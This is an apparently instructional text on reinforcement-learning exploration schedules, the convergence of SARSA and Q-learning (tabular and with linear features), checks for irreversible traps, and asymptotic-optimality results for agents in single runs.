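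Singh and colleagues work out how slowly. Let $C(s)$ be the difference between the highest and the lowest current estimate in state $s$. None of the $m$ terms in the denominator exceeds the term for the best action, so

$$\Pr(a \mid s) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{m}\, e^{-\beta\,(\max_b Q(s,b) - Q(s,a))} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{m}\, e^{-\beta\, C(s)}$$

Setting $\beta = \ln n(s)/C(s)$ makes the last expression equal to $1/(m\,n(s))$, and the sum over visits is infinite. Because the rewards are bounded, the estimates and $C(s)$ stay bounded, so $\beta$ goes to infinity. The agent must recompute $C(s)$ from its table at each visit. If all the estimates in a state are equal, $C(s)$ is zero and the formula divides by zero, but any finite $\beta$ then gives every action the same probability.

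With two actions, this schedule picks the one with the lower estimate with probability $1/(n+1)$, however far apart the estimates are. With three or more, the agent can keep picking an action often for a very long time if its estimate is close to the best. If the estimates are 1, 0.9 and 0, then $C(s) = 1$, and the weight of the middle action relative to the best is $n^{-0.1}$. After a million visits, the agent still picks the middle action 20% of the time and the worst one less than once in a million.

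This increases the regret, the total expected reward an agent loses compared with always acting optimally. *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues, 2017) points out that, for any small positive $\alpha$, there are tasks where the schedule of Singh and colleagues makes regret over $T$ rounds grow at least as fast as $T^{1-\alpha}$. The three-action example is such a task, with $\alpha = 0.1$.

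Raising $\beta$ faster can do more harm. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while the other gives 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, so the uncertain action is better on average. The agent tries each once and gets 0 from the uncertain action. The gap between the estimates is now 0.5, so the safe rate is $\beta = 2 \ln n$. With $\beta = 4 \ln n$ instead, the agent picks the uncertain action in round $n$ with probability $1/(1+n^2)$. These probabilities have a finite sum, and the chance that the agent never returns to the better action is 68%. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove more generally that, with rewards between 0 and 1, for any inverse temperature above $2 \ln t$ from the first round onwards there is a two-action task in which regret grows in proportion to $T$.

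### One clock for all states

Many programs keep a single count of steps or episodes and use it in every state. Chi's (2023) lecture slides, *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, list ε-greedy with $\varepsilon = 1/k$ as GLIE, with the index $k$ shared by all states. This is correct if greedy behaviour keeps taking the agent through every state at a steady rate, but the schedule can fail to be GLIE if the agent needs exploratory moves to reach some states.

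In the corridor from the earlier sections, suppose the door to the left of cell 1 now gives a reward of 0.1. The robot has found this reward but not the charger. Its entries for left are 0.1, 0.09 and 0.081, each higher than the entry for right in the same cell. Every episode starts in cell 1, so the robot has to make at least three exploratory moves to reach the charger.

With $\varepsilon = 0.9/t$, where $t$ counts all the robot's steps, each exploratory move to the right has probability $0.45/t$. The probability of three in a row is about $0.09/t^3$, and its sum over all $t$ is finite. If the robot is in this position at step 100, the chance that it ever reaches the charger is about 5 in a million.

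The failure begins in cell 2, one cell from the start. The robot enters this cell infinitely often, because entering it takes only one exploratory move and the sum of $0.45/t$ is infinite. Going right from there takes a second exploratory move, and the sum of $1/t^2$ is finite, so the robot goes right in cell 2 only finitely many times. This violates infinite exploration and means the robot eventually stops visiting cell 3. The GLIE condition does not cover states that the agent stops visiting, but the convergence proof still needs correct entries for them.

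Keeping a separate counter $n(s)$ for each state fixes the problem. When the robot first enters cell 3, that cell's counter is 1, so ε there is 0.9 no matter how late in training this happens. With the schedule $0.9/n(s)$, the robot then tries every action in every state infinitely often, but exploration is slow. In a million episodes that start in cell 1, it makes only about six or seven exploratory moves into cell 2, compared with about 900 under $0.9/\sqrt{n(s)}$.

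If a program has to use one clock, Orseau and Armstrong show that $\varepsilon = c/\log t$ works in any finite communicating environment. Their argument uses the environment's diameter $M$, a number of steps within which some policy can get from any state to any other on average. By Markov's inequality, that policy arrives within $2M$ steps with probability at least 1/2. The agent follows it by chance if each random pick happens to match, so, leaving interruptions aside, the probability that it reaches a given state and then takes a given action there is at least

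$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{c}{m \log (t+2M)}\right)^{2M+1}$$

The sum of this over successive stretches of $2M+1$ steps is infinite, because any fixed power of $\log t$ grows more slowly than $t$. Infinite exploration then follows from the extended Borel–Cantelli lemma.

In the corridor with the rewarded door, the robot on the schedule $0.9/\ln t$ would reach the charger about once in 29,000 episodes around step one million. The drawback is that ε falls slowly. It is still 6.5% by then and about 3.3% by step $10^{12}$. The guarantee is also of little practical use for distant states. If a state lies ten exploratory moves away and each must be one particular action out of ten, the agent reaches it about once in $10^{22}$ attempts at step one million.

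The schedule $\varepsilon = c/t^d$ lies between these two. If reaching and trying a state-action pair takes $k$ exploratory moves in total, the probability of trying it shrinks as $1/t^{dk}$, and the sum of these probabilities over time is infinite only if $dk$ is at most 1. The charger takes three exploratory moves, so $d$ can be at most 1/3. A designer who does not know the largest $k$ among the pairs cannot choose a safe $d$ in advance, but $c/\log t$ is safe for any $k$.

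Boltzmann exploration runs into the same difficulty. Boyajian, Clausen and colleagues (2020), in *On the convergence of projective-simulation-based reinforcement learning in Markov decision processes*, needed a schedule that depends only on the episode number $k$. In the worst case the agent may have to pass through all $n_s$ non-terminal states to reach a given one, choosing an unattractive action in each. They therefore limit the inverse temperature to

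$$\beta_k \le \frac{\ln k}{2\, n_s B}$$

where $B$ is a bound on the estimates. For three states and estimates up to 1, this allows $\beta = 2.3$ after a million episodes. A robot with the original corridor's correct table would then still go the wrong way in cell 2 on 40% of its visits. With 100 states, $\beta$ would be 0.07 and the choices close to random. The limit is sufficient but not always necessary, and a higher inverse temperature may also work in an environment where states are easier to reach.

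Work on regret also favours slow decay. *Regret and Sample Complexity of Online Q-Learning via Concentration of Stochastic Approximation* (Singh, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) gave the first regret bounds for ordinary Q-learning in continuing tasks with discounting, using a single step count for the whole table. Its best result for a smoothed form of ε-greedy exploration has $\varepsilon = 1/t^d$ with $d$ just below 0.1, so ε is still about 25% after a million steps. Regret over $N$ steps then grows at most slightly faster than $N^{0.9}$. Halving the bound on the average loss per step takes about a thousand times as many steps.

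Their Boltzmann schedule has $\beta = b \ln t$, and the result depends on the smallest gap between a best and a non-best action. The proof requires a small $b$, at most 1/80 with the corridor's rewards, discount factor and smallest gap. The bound then grows as about $N^{0.999}$, which is barely better than no guarantee. These are upper bounds, so actual agents may lose much less.

### Exploring first and then committing

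Another common plan is to explore for a fixed period and act greedily from then on. Tanimoto and Fukumizu (2024), in *State-Separated SARSA*, use this plan for tasks where the reward for an action depends on how long ago the agent last took it. For the first 10% of rounds, the agent picks the action it has tried least often in the current state, and after that it always takes the greedy action. They call this plan GLIE because it ends up greedy, but acknowledge that it does not guarantee infinitely many updates. It does not meet the definition of GLIE given by Singh and colleagues, which requires infinite exploration.

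In their simulations of tasks with six actions and 100,000 rounds, a learner following the plan found the optimal policy in most runs. Such plans also have theoretical support. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that a Boltzmann agent that explores heavily for a long initial period has regret that grows only as $\log T$, if the designer knows the number of rounds $T$ and the gap between the best action and the rest.

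A schedule that explores for the first 10% of a run and then sets ε to zero has no way to recover from a wrong estimate. The first 10% is also defined only if the run has a planned end. A longer run would have a longer exploration phase and a smaller chance of error, but each run still commits after a finite number of tries, and no fixed number is enough in every environment. Keeping a small ε after the exploration phase, such as $c/\sqrt{n(s)}$, fixes this.

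### Checking a schedule against the visit counts

To check a schedule, log the number of visits to each state, the number of tries of each action there, and the probability with which the agent picked each action. The probabilities matter because counts can mislead. An action with no exploratory tries in a million visits looks like a fault, but under $0.9/n$ with ten actions it happens 27% of the time. No finite log can show that a sum is infinite, so the formula in the code needs checking as well. The counts are still useful for finding the common mistakes:

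| Mistake | How it shows in the visit counts |
|---|---|
| ε reaches exactly zero, as in linear decay | Tries of non-greedy actions stop in every state at the same step |
| ε decays exponentially | Tries of non-greedy actions are frequent at first, then level off for good |
| ε stops at a floor such as 0.05 | Each non-greedy action keeps a constant share of the visits, equal to the floor divided by the number of actions |
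| ε is $c/t$ on one clock | States on the usual route keep gaining visits, while states several exploratory moves away stop gaining any |
| The inverse temperature rises too fast | An action whose first few rewards were poor stays at a handful of tries, while others in the same state reach thousands |
| The inverse temperature rises too slowly | Good and bad actions still have similar counts late in training |
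| The agent explores first and then commits | Counts within a state are nearly equal until the switch, after which only greedy actions gain tries |

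## Choosing between SARSA and Q-learning

If ε stops falling at a floor such as 0.05, the schedule is not GLIE. Q-learning's estimates still converge to $Q^*$, because they need only infinite visits. SARSA's estimates converge to different values, because SARSA evaluates the agent's actual behaviour, including its random moves. Under a GLIE schedule, both rules end with the same estimates and optimal behaviour.

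### Why SARSA converges under GLIE

Singh and colleagues prove the result by treating SARSA as Q-learning with an extra error. For SARSA, the error in a new result is

$$F_t(s,a) = \underbrace{r + \gamma \max_b Q_t(s',b) - Q^*(s,a)}_{\text{Q-learning's error}} + \underbrace{\gamma\bigl[Q_t(s',a') - \max_b Q_t(s',b)\bigr]}_{\text{gap}}$$

The gap is zero when the agent's next action $a'$ is greedy and negative when the agent picks an action with a lower estimate. The expected new error is therefore at most $\gamma$ times the largest error in the table, plus the expected size of the gap. The lemma behind the earlier Q-learning proofs does not allow this extra term, so Singh and colleagues extended it to allow one that converges to zero.

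For an ε-greedy agent with two actions, the expected gap between the Q-learning and SARSA targets is $\gamma\,\varepsilon/2$ times the difference between the two estimates in the next state. In the corridor with a correct table, moving right from cell 2 leads to a cell with entries of 1 and 0.81. With ε = 0.1, the expected gap is 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.19, or about 0.009. With ε = 0.01, it is a tenth of that.

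The gap might not vanish if the estimates grew as fast as ε fell, so the proof also has to show that the estimates stay bounded. Singh and colleagues compare SARSA with two imaginary learners that update the same pairs in the same order and see the same rewards. One is a Q-learner, which uses the highest estimate in the next state, and the other uses the lowest. SARSA uses the estimate for the action the agent chose, which lies between the two. If all three start from the same table, every SARSA entry stays between the other learners' entries for the same pair. Both of the other learners converge (the second to the values for an agent that always takes the worst action), so SARSA's estimates can't grow without limit. A simpler argument would do if the rewards came from a fixed range, but the theorem also covers unbounded rewards with finite variance.

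The proof that SARSA converges to the optimal values uses both GLIE properties. Infinite exploration lets the step sizes for each state-action pair sum to infinity. Greediness in the limit removes the gap between SARSA's update target, which uses the value of the next action taken, and Q-learning's, which uses the highest value among the next actions. Q-learning therefore needs greediness in the limit only if its behaviour, as well as its value estimates, must become optimal.

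### When exploration never ends

Singh and colleagues also ask what SARSA learns if the agent keeps exploring at a constant rate. Their second theorem covers policies that rank the actions by their current estimates and give each rank a fixed probability. Constant ε-greedy exploration is one of these. With three actions and ε = 0.3, the top-ranked action has probability 0.8 and the others have 0.1 each. Let $T(i)$ be the probability of rank $i$. If every rank has a positive probability and the environment is communicating, SARSA's estimates converge with probability one to the unique solution of

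$$\bar{Q}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \sum_{i=1}^{m} T(i)\,\bar{Q}_{(i)}(s')$$

where $\bar{Q}_{(i)}(s')$ is the $i$-th highest value in state $s'$. The only change from the Bellman optimality equation is that a weighted average replaces the maximum. If no entry in a table changes by more than some amount, the $i$-th highest entry doesn't either, and nor does an average with fixed weights. The updates therefore contract the errors by the factor $\gamma$, just as in Q-learning, with no gap term to remove.

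Their third theorem shows that ranking the actions by $\bar{Q}$ gives the best policy available to an agent that has to keep these probabilities. The proof constructs a second environment in which each action is a complete ranking of the original actions, so three original actions become six. The best ranking always gives the largest probability to the action with the highest value, which yields the equation for $\bar{Q}$ again.

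The best policy for an agent that keeps exploring may differ from the best policy for one that doesn't. In the three-state example from the first section, which has a discount factor of 0.9, a SARSA learner that explores half the time would learn values of 58.6 for the first action and 58.8 for the second, and choose the second. A Q-learner exploring at the same rate would learn 75.8 and 74.9, and prefer the first. Preferring the first action while exploring loses only 0.2 here, but Singh and colleagues note that the loss can be larger in other environments.

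They also point out a weakness in the result, which they call "somewhat self-contradictory". The step sizes have to shrink to zero, so the agent eventually learns almost nothing from exploring, even though exploring still lowers its reward. A constant step size would let the agent keep adapting, but its estimates would keep fluctuating.

These theorems do not cover Boltzmann exploration at a fixed temperature, because its probabilities depend on the values of the estimates and not just on their ranks. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the two estimates in a state are 2 and 0. Their average, weighted by the action probabilities, is 1.76. Raising the first estimate by 0.1 and lowering the second by 0.1 increases this average by 0.119. Even after multiplying by a discount factor of 0.9, the increase is 0.107, which is more than either estimate changed, so the contraction argument fails.

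The theorem from 2000 covers tabular SARSA with constant ε, so Zhang, Tachet des Combes and Laroche (2023) are too pessimistic when they write, in *On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation*, that nothing is known about tabular SARSA when the policy does not depend on time. Their doubt is justified for Boltzmann exploration at a low fixed temperature.

### Cliff walking

Cliff walking, an example from Sutton and Barto's textbook, is the standard illustration of how the two rules differ. The agent crosses a grid four cells high and twelve wide, from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The ten cells between these corners are a cliff. In lecture slides from the University of British Columbia (UBC, 2021), each step has a reward of −1, and stepping into the cliff has a reward of −100 and sends the agent back to the start.

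Q-learning learns the shortest route, which goes up one cell, along the edge and down to the goal in 13 steps. With ε = 0.1 and four actions, however, each particular random move has a probability of 2.5%. The route has eleven cells where one wrong move leads over the edge, so the agent falls on about 24% of its attempts. SARSA includes these falls in its estimates and learns to walk further from the edge. In *Comparison of Q-learning and SARSA Reinforcement Learning Models on Cliff Walking Problem*, Zhong reports this pattern in simulations, where SARSA took a safer but longer route.

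The better route depends on ε. Walking one row further up adds two steps and avoids nearly all of the risk on ten cells. A fall reduces the return by about 106 more than an ordinary step does, including the lost progress. By this rough calculation, the edge is the better route only if ε is below about 0.75%. A SARSA learner on a GLIE schedule will therefore move to the edge eventually, but perhaps very late. The schedule $\varepsilon = 0.9/\sqrt{n(s)}$ reaches 0.75% after about 14,000 visits to a cell.

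Lowering ε also stops the Q-learner from falling. In *Part 4* of a tutorial series, the blogger smasoudrezvani reduced ε from 1 to 0.01 over 2,000 episodes. The Q-learner did badly at first and then overtook SARSA, because it already had the right values for the edge route and only needed to stop making random moves.

### Expected SARSA

SARSA's updates are noisier than they need to be. In the corridor example from the first section, the robot has estimates of 1 for right and 0 for left in cell 3. After a move from cell 2 into cell 3 with ε = 0.1, SARSA's target is 0.9 with probability 0.95 and 0 with probability 0.05. The agent knows these probabilities, because they come from its own policy, so it can use the average:

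$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\Bigl(r + \gamma \sum_b \pi(b \mid s')\,Q(s',b)\Bigr)$$

Here $\pi(b \mid s')$ is the probability that the agent takes action $b$ in state $s'$. This rule is called Expected SARSA, and in the example its target is always 0.855. *A Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of Expected Sarsa* (van Seijen, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2009) proved that it converges under the same conditions as SARSA. Its updates have lower variance than SARSA's, which allows larger step sizes and faster learning. In a deterministic environment the variance is zero, so the step size can be 1.

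Expected SARSA still learns the value of exploratory behaviour, so it reaches $Q^*$ only if exploration fades out. It also can't remove noise that comes from the environment, such as slipping wheels. If the formula uses the greedy policy's probabilities instead of the agent's own, the rule becomes Q-learning. Expected SARSA needs little extra computation in a table with few actions, so there is usually little reason to prefer ordinary SARSA.

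### Which rule to use

If only the final policy matters, Q-learning is the better choice. This is usually the case when designers train an agent in a simulator and switch off its random moves before using it. They can explore heavily throughout training without harming Q-learning's estimates, even if ε never reaches zero. A SARSA learner trained on the cliff with ε = 0.1 would keep taking the detour after the random moves had stopped, when the detour no longer helps.

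Steady exploration also makes the estimates converge faster. In simulations by Nanda and Chen, Q-learning was slower when the agent's choices followed its current estimates than when it explored in a fixed way, but the agent behaved better while it was learning. Their bound on how far its behaviour falls short of optimal contains a term that grows with $\varepsilon^2$, so less exploration improves the behaviour but slows the learning. But the bound is too loose for choosing $\varepsilon$. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, that term alone is 1,200, although the squared shortfall cannot exceed 400 when rewards lie between −1 and 1.

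Expected SARSA with a constant ε is more suitable if the agent will keep exploring while in use, which a designer might want because the rewards could change later. Q-learning's table would describe an agent that never makes random moves, rather than the one in use.

When exploratory mistakes are harmful during training, Expected SARSA with a slowly falling GLIE schedule is a reasonable choice. The agent avoids risky states while it still makes many random moves, and takes the shorter route once random moves are rare. But its estimates cannot reflect a penalty until it has received one. A SARSA learner falls off the cliff several times before it learns to avoid the edge, and no update rule makes the first fall less likely. If even one fall is unacceptable, the designer has to train the agent in a simulator or remove the action that causes the fall.

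Removed actions affect the two rules differently. In the corridor, a software block on going left in cell 3 could leave that entry frozen at 5, and Q-learning would spread the error to other entries. SARSA never uses the frozen entry, because the agent never takes the action. Expected SARSA ignores it too, provided that the probabilities in the formula give the blocked action zero weight. With a GLIE policy over the remaining actions, both rules then learn the correct values for the environment without that action. (Interruptions by people also change the behaviour that SARSA evaluates.)

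Anyone inspecting a trained agent therefore needs to know which rule produced its table. After training with a constant ε, a Q-learning table may be close to $Q^*$, whereas a SARSA table approximates $\bar{Q}$ even if the agent trained for a long time and tried every action many times.

### Replacing the table with features

A table is impractical when there are too many states to visit. The usual replacement is function approximation, in which a formula with adjustable weights supplies all the estimates. In the linear case, the designer describes each state-action pair by a list of numbers, its features $\phi(s,a)$, and the estimate is a weighted sum of them:

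$$Q_w(s,a) = \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(s,a)$$

SARSA then adjusts every weight in proportion to its feature:

$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\bigl[r + \gamma\,Q_w(s',a') - Q_w(s,a)\bigr]\,\phi(s,a)$$

A table is the special case of function approximation with one feature per state-action pair. In general, pairs share weights, so an update for one pair changes the estimates for others. This lets the agent generalise to pairs it has never tried, but the convergence proofs for tables no longer apply.

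With linear function approximation, Q-learning's weights can grow without limit, as they do in a well-known counterexample by Leemon Baird. In *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro (2008) give a condition under which linear Q-learning converges, which they corrected in November 2026. The features of the actions the agent takes must cover those of every possible greedy policy, with a margin that grows with $\gamma$. If the features have the same length for all actions, the condition can hold only for $\gamma$ below about 0.71. Melo and colleagues expect it to hold rarely in practice. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For a table with two actions and coin-toss exploration, it would require $\gamma$ below 0.5, yet tabular Q-learning converges for every $\gamma$ below 1.

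SARSA is more stable. Gordon proved in *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* (2000) that the weights of linear SARSA end up in a bounded region with probability one if ε is constant and the policy stays fixed within each episode. For any fixed policy, the updates draw the weights towards a particular point. A finite environment has only finitely many ε-greedy policies, so all these points lie within some bounded region. The weights may keep moving from one point towards another forever, but they can't diverge. Gordon adds that the bound is too loose to show that the resulting estimates are useful.

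This endless switching is called chattering. Zhang and colleagues illustrate it with a small environment that Gordon devised in 1996. The agent chooses between two actions with no immediate reward. One leads to a state where the next reward is −2, the other to a state where it is −1. Because the two later states share a weight, the learner cannot represent the difference between them. With ε = 0.1, the shared weight moves towards −1.95 while the agent prefers the worse action and towards −1.05 while it prefers the better one. The estimates for both actions follow the shared weight, so neither estimate stays above the other. The agent tries both actions infinitely often, and more exploration would not help.

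### Why GLIE conflicts with the linear theorems

Melo and colleagues proved that linear SARSA converges to a single point in a finite environment if exploration never stops and the policy changes smoothly with the weights. The smoothness condition limits the policy's Lipschitz constant, which bounds how much the action probabilities can change when the weights change slightly. An ε-greedy policy has no Lipschitz constant, because a tiny change in the weights can switch the greedy action.

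This condition conflicts with GLIE. As exploration fades, the policy approaches the greedy one and stops being smooth. The proof also uses a fixed lower limit on the probability of every action, which no longer holds when ε goes to zero. Tabular SARSA reaches $Q^*$ only if exploration fades out, but with linear features the same fading violates the theorem's conditions.

Newer results give rates of convergence, but most of them keep the smoothness condition. Mangold, Berthier and Moulines (2025), in *Convergence Guarantees for Federated SARSA with Local Training and Heterogeneous Agents*, include an analysis of a single SARSA learner that holds its policy fixed for blocks of steps. To bring the mean squared error in the weights down to about $\xi^2$, it needs a number of samples that grows roughly as $1/\xi^2$, but a number of policy changes that grows only as $\log(1/\xi)$. Their agent uses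 Boltzmann exploration, and the proof requires

$$80\,G\,\beta\,m\,\tau \le a$$

where $G$ bounds the size of an update, $\beta$ is the inverse temperature, $m$ is the number of actions, $\tau$ measures how many steps the agent needs to forget its starting state, and $a$ measures how strongly the average update draws the weights towards their limit.

This condition is very restrictive. By the paper's definitions, $a$ is at most $1+\gamma$, and $G$ is at least $4(1+\gamma)$ times the maximum length allowed for the weights, so $\beta$ times the difference between any two estimates is at most $1/(160m)$. With two actions, the agent can therefore take its preferred action at most about 50.1% of the time. Zhang and colleagues likewise object that earlier results of this kind force the policy to be almost uniformly random. Nanda and Chen also conclude that, because SARSA has to become nearly greedy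 to reach $Q^*$, these finite-time guarantees do not show that it gets there, even when the features form a table.

Zhang and colleagues avoid the limit on smoothness but prove less. They study a learner that pulls its weights back whenever they leave a large ball. If the rewards are small enough relative to the smoothness of the policy, the expected distance from a particular point falls below a fixed bound, and the weights end up in a smaller ball. They acknowledge that this ball may still be large and that the theorem concerns the weights, not how well the agent performs. They also cite linear SARSA agents that played Atari games with ε = 0.01, far outside the range where anyone has proved convergence to a point.

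### Results from 2025 and 2026

For linear Q-learning, the main advance concerns how the agent explores. *Extensions of Robbins-Siegmund Theorem with Applications in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives new convergence results for a policy that mixes uniformly random actions with Boltzmann exploration. The inverse temperature is

$$\beta = \frac{\kappa_0}{\max(1, \lVert w \rVert)}$$

where $\kappa_0$ is a constant and $\lVert w \rVert$ is the length of the weight vector. Once that length exceeds 1, doubling all the weights leaves the action probabilities unchanged, so growing weights don't make the agent greedier. Earlier work had shown that this keeps linear Q-learning stable without changing its update rule. The new results can also be applied to SARSA's chattering. With a fixed $\kappa_0$, however, the policy never becomes greedy, so the agent does not meet the GLIE conditions.

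Exploring more randomly can make a linear learner less stable. *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning* (2026) compares the temperature-adjusted policy with a coin toss between two actions, for a learner with a single weight. The average updates are stable in all three cases under the temperature-adjusted policy but in only one under the coin toss, even though a coin toss is a good way to explore when the values are stored in a table.

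*Implicit Q-Learning and SARSA* (2026) addresses sensitivity to the step size with implicit updates, in which the new weights appear on both sides of the equation. This shortens steps that would otherwise be too large. The paper gives finite-time bounds for linear SARSA with these updates but still assumes a smooth policy.

Researchers disagree about whether shrinking step sizes stop the chattering. Zhang and colleagues, following Gordon, hold that they only slow it down. *Convergent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Stochastic Shortest Path Problem* (2025) reports experiments in which it disappeared after some time. The two accounts are compatible, because switching that keeps slowing down looks as if it has stopped in a finite run. The 2025 experiments also used a smooth policy instead of an ε-greedy one. An actor-critic learner, which keeps separate weights for its policy and its value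 estimates, did not chatter at all.

Even if the weights settle, the policy may be poor. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (2025) cites work in which learners with function approximation converged to suboptimal policies, sometimes the worst one available. Approximation errors can cause such failures even with infinite data, so visit counts alone cannot rule them out. An inspector should also log the greedy action in a sample of states and look at each training run separately. Zhang and colleagues plot single runs because averaging can cancel out the peaks and valleys of chattering.

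## Checking that every state can be reached again

Once an agent can no longer return to a state, no exploration schedule or update rule can make it try more actions there. Singh and colleagues therefore assume a communicating environment, in which the agent can get from every state to every other. This is a property of the environment, so it cannot be confirmed from a log of the agent's exploration probabilities.

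### How the GLIE proof uses the assumption

GLIE guarantees infinitely many tries of each action only in the states that the agent visits infinitely often, so we still have to prove that these include every state. For any run, let $C$ be the set of states visited infinitely often. $C$ contains at least one state, because the run is endless and the number of states is finite. Suppose that $C$ doesn't contain every state. In a communicating environment, some route leads from a state in $C$ to a state outside it. This route must include a step from a state $s$ in $C$ to a state $s'$ outside it, so some action $a$ has $P(s' \mid s,a) > 0$.

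The agent keeps returning to $s$, so it tries $a$ infinitely often, and each try has the same chance of leading to $s'$. With probability one, it therefore reaches $s'$ infinitely often. But then $s'$ belongs in the collection, which is a contradiction.

A communicating environment does not make up for a schedule that fades too fast, such as $\varepsilon = 0.9/t$ in the corridor with the rewarded door. The number of states must also be finite. In an endless corridor, a robot could drift to the right forever and visit each cell only a few times, even though it could turn back at any moment.

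### A trap with two states

Suppose a robot starts on a landing. At each step it can stay there, for a reward of 0.5, or jump down into a basement, for no reward. In the basement it can wait or search, but it has no way back up.

If the robot never jumps, it never tries anything in the basement. If it does jump, it does so exactly once and never again tries either action on the landing. Infinite visitation therefore fails in every run, whatever the learning policy.

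When $\varepsilon = 0.9/n(s)$ and the greedy action is to stay, the robot jumps within 1,000 steps in 97% of runs and within a million steps in 99.9%. The learning policy is still GLIE because the agent stops visiting the landing, so checking only the two GLIE properties would not reveal the problem.

When the robot jumps, the basement's entries are still 0, so the entry for jumping stays at 0 forever. If searching the basement gives a reward of 1 per step, then with $\gamma = 0.9$ jumping is worth 9, and the robot was right to jump even though its estimate is wrong. If the basement gives no reward, the estimate of 0 is correct, but the robot has given up steady rewards worth 5. A schedule that violates infinite exploration, such as $\varepsilon = 0.9/n(s)^2$, would have done better in that case, because it keeps the robot on the landing forever in 41% of runs.

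### Resets, and what they fail to restore

If the trainer puts the robot back on the landing every 100 steps, the robot visits the landing infinitely often. With a separate counter for each state, it then tries all four state-action pairs infinitely often. A reset acts as an extra path from every state to the start, so every state that the agent can reach from the start lies on a loop through the start.

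The last update before such a reset should still use the estimated value of the state the robot had reached. Using 0 instead would teach the robot that rewards stop after 100 steps, when that limit is only part of the training set-up.

To check an environment, ask which actions the agent cannot undo, and whether the reset undoes them. In a small environment a program can answer both questions. It draws an arrow from one state to another wherever some action can lead there, adds arrows for the resets, and checks that a route connects every state to every other. (States that the agent cannot reach from the start can be left out.) In a large environment someone has to go through the irreversible actions by hand:

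| Action | Can the agent undo it? | Does the reset undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Moving one cell along the corridor | Yes | Not needed |
| Jumping into the basement of a simulated building | No | Yes |
| Deleting a file in a test folder | No | Only if the reset restores the folder from a copy |
| Breaking the gripper of a real robot | No | Only if someone repairs it between episodes |
| Sending an email to a customer | No | No |

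Visit counts may not reveal a problem like the broken gripper. If the table has one entry for "on the landing", its count keeps rising after the gripper breaks, even though the robot can never again be on the landing with a working gripper. A reset has to restore everything that affects later rewards and transitions, whether or not the agent's table records it. Tampering with the reward process is irreversible in the same way if the change outlasts the episode. An ordinary trap is easier to spot because a whole group of states stops gaining visits at the same step while the other counts keep rising.

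### Optimality in a single run

An agent that works outside a simulator may get only one run, with no resets. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined two standards for such an agent. They allow the environment to respond to the whole history of actions and observations, as long as a computer program could generate its responses. The value of a policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$, after the history $h_t$ up to time $t$, is

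$$V_\mu^\pi(h_t) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k} \,\Big|\, h_t\Bigr]$$

where the factor $1-\gamma$ keeps values between 0 and 1 if the rewards lie in that range. (Lattimore and Hutter also allow other forms of discounting.) Let $V_\mu^*$ be the value of the best policy from the same point.

- Strong asymptotic optimality: in every environment of the class, $V_\mu^*(h_t) - V_\mu^\pi(h_t)$ tends to zero.
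- Weak asymptotic optimality: in every environment of the class, the average of this gap over the first $n$ steps tends to zero as $n$ grows.

A weakly optimal agent can make serious mistakes forever, provided that they take up a vanishing share of its time.

Both standards compare the agent with the best policy from its current position, so the robot in an empty basement counts as optimal because no policy could earn anything there. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that an agent that walked into an inescapable "hell" would meet their definition, and they see no way for learning algorithms to avoid this in environments with traps.

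Lattimore and Hutter proved that no policy is strongly optimal in all deterministic computable environments. Their argument compares two environments. In the first, "up" gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" gives 0, so a strongly optimal agent must eventually stop choosing "down" many times in a row. The second is identical, except that a long enough run of "down" after that time makes a reward of 1 available forever. The agent never tries such a run, so it never sees a difference between the two environments and fails in the second.

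They considered only policies in which the history fixes the next action. The argument fails for agents that explore randomly, because they can make long stretches of "down" ever less likely without ruling them out. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) proves that Inq, an agent whose probability of exploring depends on how much it expects to learn, meets the strong standard if its planning horizon stays bounded.

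Plain ε-greedy exploration would not be enough. Suppose an opportunity arises only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. With $\varepsilon = 1/t$, the probabilities of exploring at those steps add up to 1, so the agent may never take the opportunity. A slower decay would solve this case but fail for opportunities that arise more rarely.

### An agent that tries everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that agents that meet these standards are destroyed or incapacitated in dangerous environments. The theorem assumes that the agent is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, including those with chance events. It also assumes that the real environment contains no "heaven", a course of action that brings the agent's value arbitrarily close to the maximum of 1.

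The first step is a lemma that a strongly optimal agent must carry out every computable plan of any fixed length infinitely often, in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring. Suppose it carries out some plan only finitely many times, say three, in such a situation. Consider a second environment that is identical except that carrying out the plan a fourth time brings maximal reward forever. The agent can't tell the two environments apart, because it never makes the fourth attempt. In the second environment its value stays below 1 while a value of 1 is always available, so it is not asymptotically optimal there.

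The rest of the argument resembles the GLIE proof. If some plan has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time it is tried, and the opportunity to try it keeps recurring, the probability of surviving $n$ attempts is at most $0.99^n$, which tends to zero. So with probability one, the agent is either destroyed or loses any recurring opportunity to be destroyed. Cohen and colleagues describe the second outcome as incapacitation. For weakly optimal agents, they prove a slightly weaker version, in which the opportunities may continue but not at a steady rate.

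Researchers already knew that algorithms with low regret in communicating environments fall into traps when traps exist. Asymptotic optimality is a much weaker requirement than low regret, because it doesn't count losses that the agent can no longer make up, but agents that meet it also fall into traps.

The theorem has no time limit, so destruction could come after an hour or a billion years. The word "incapacitated" is also an interpretation. Cohen and colleagues concede that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated just because it cannot destroy itself. They argue that an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power to act before destruction became impossible.

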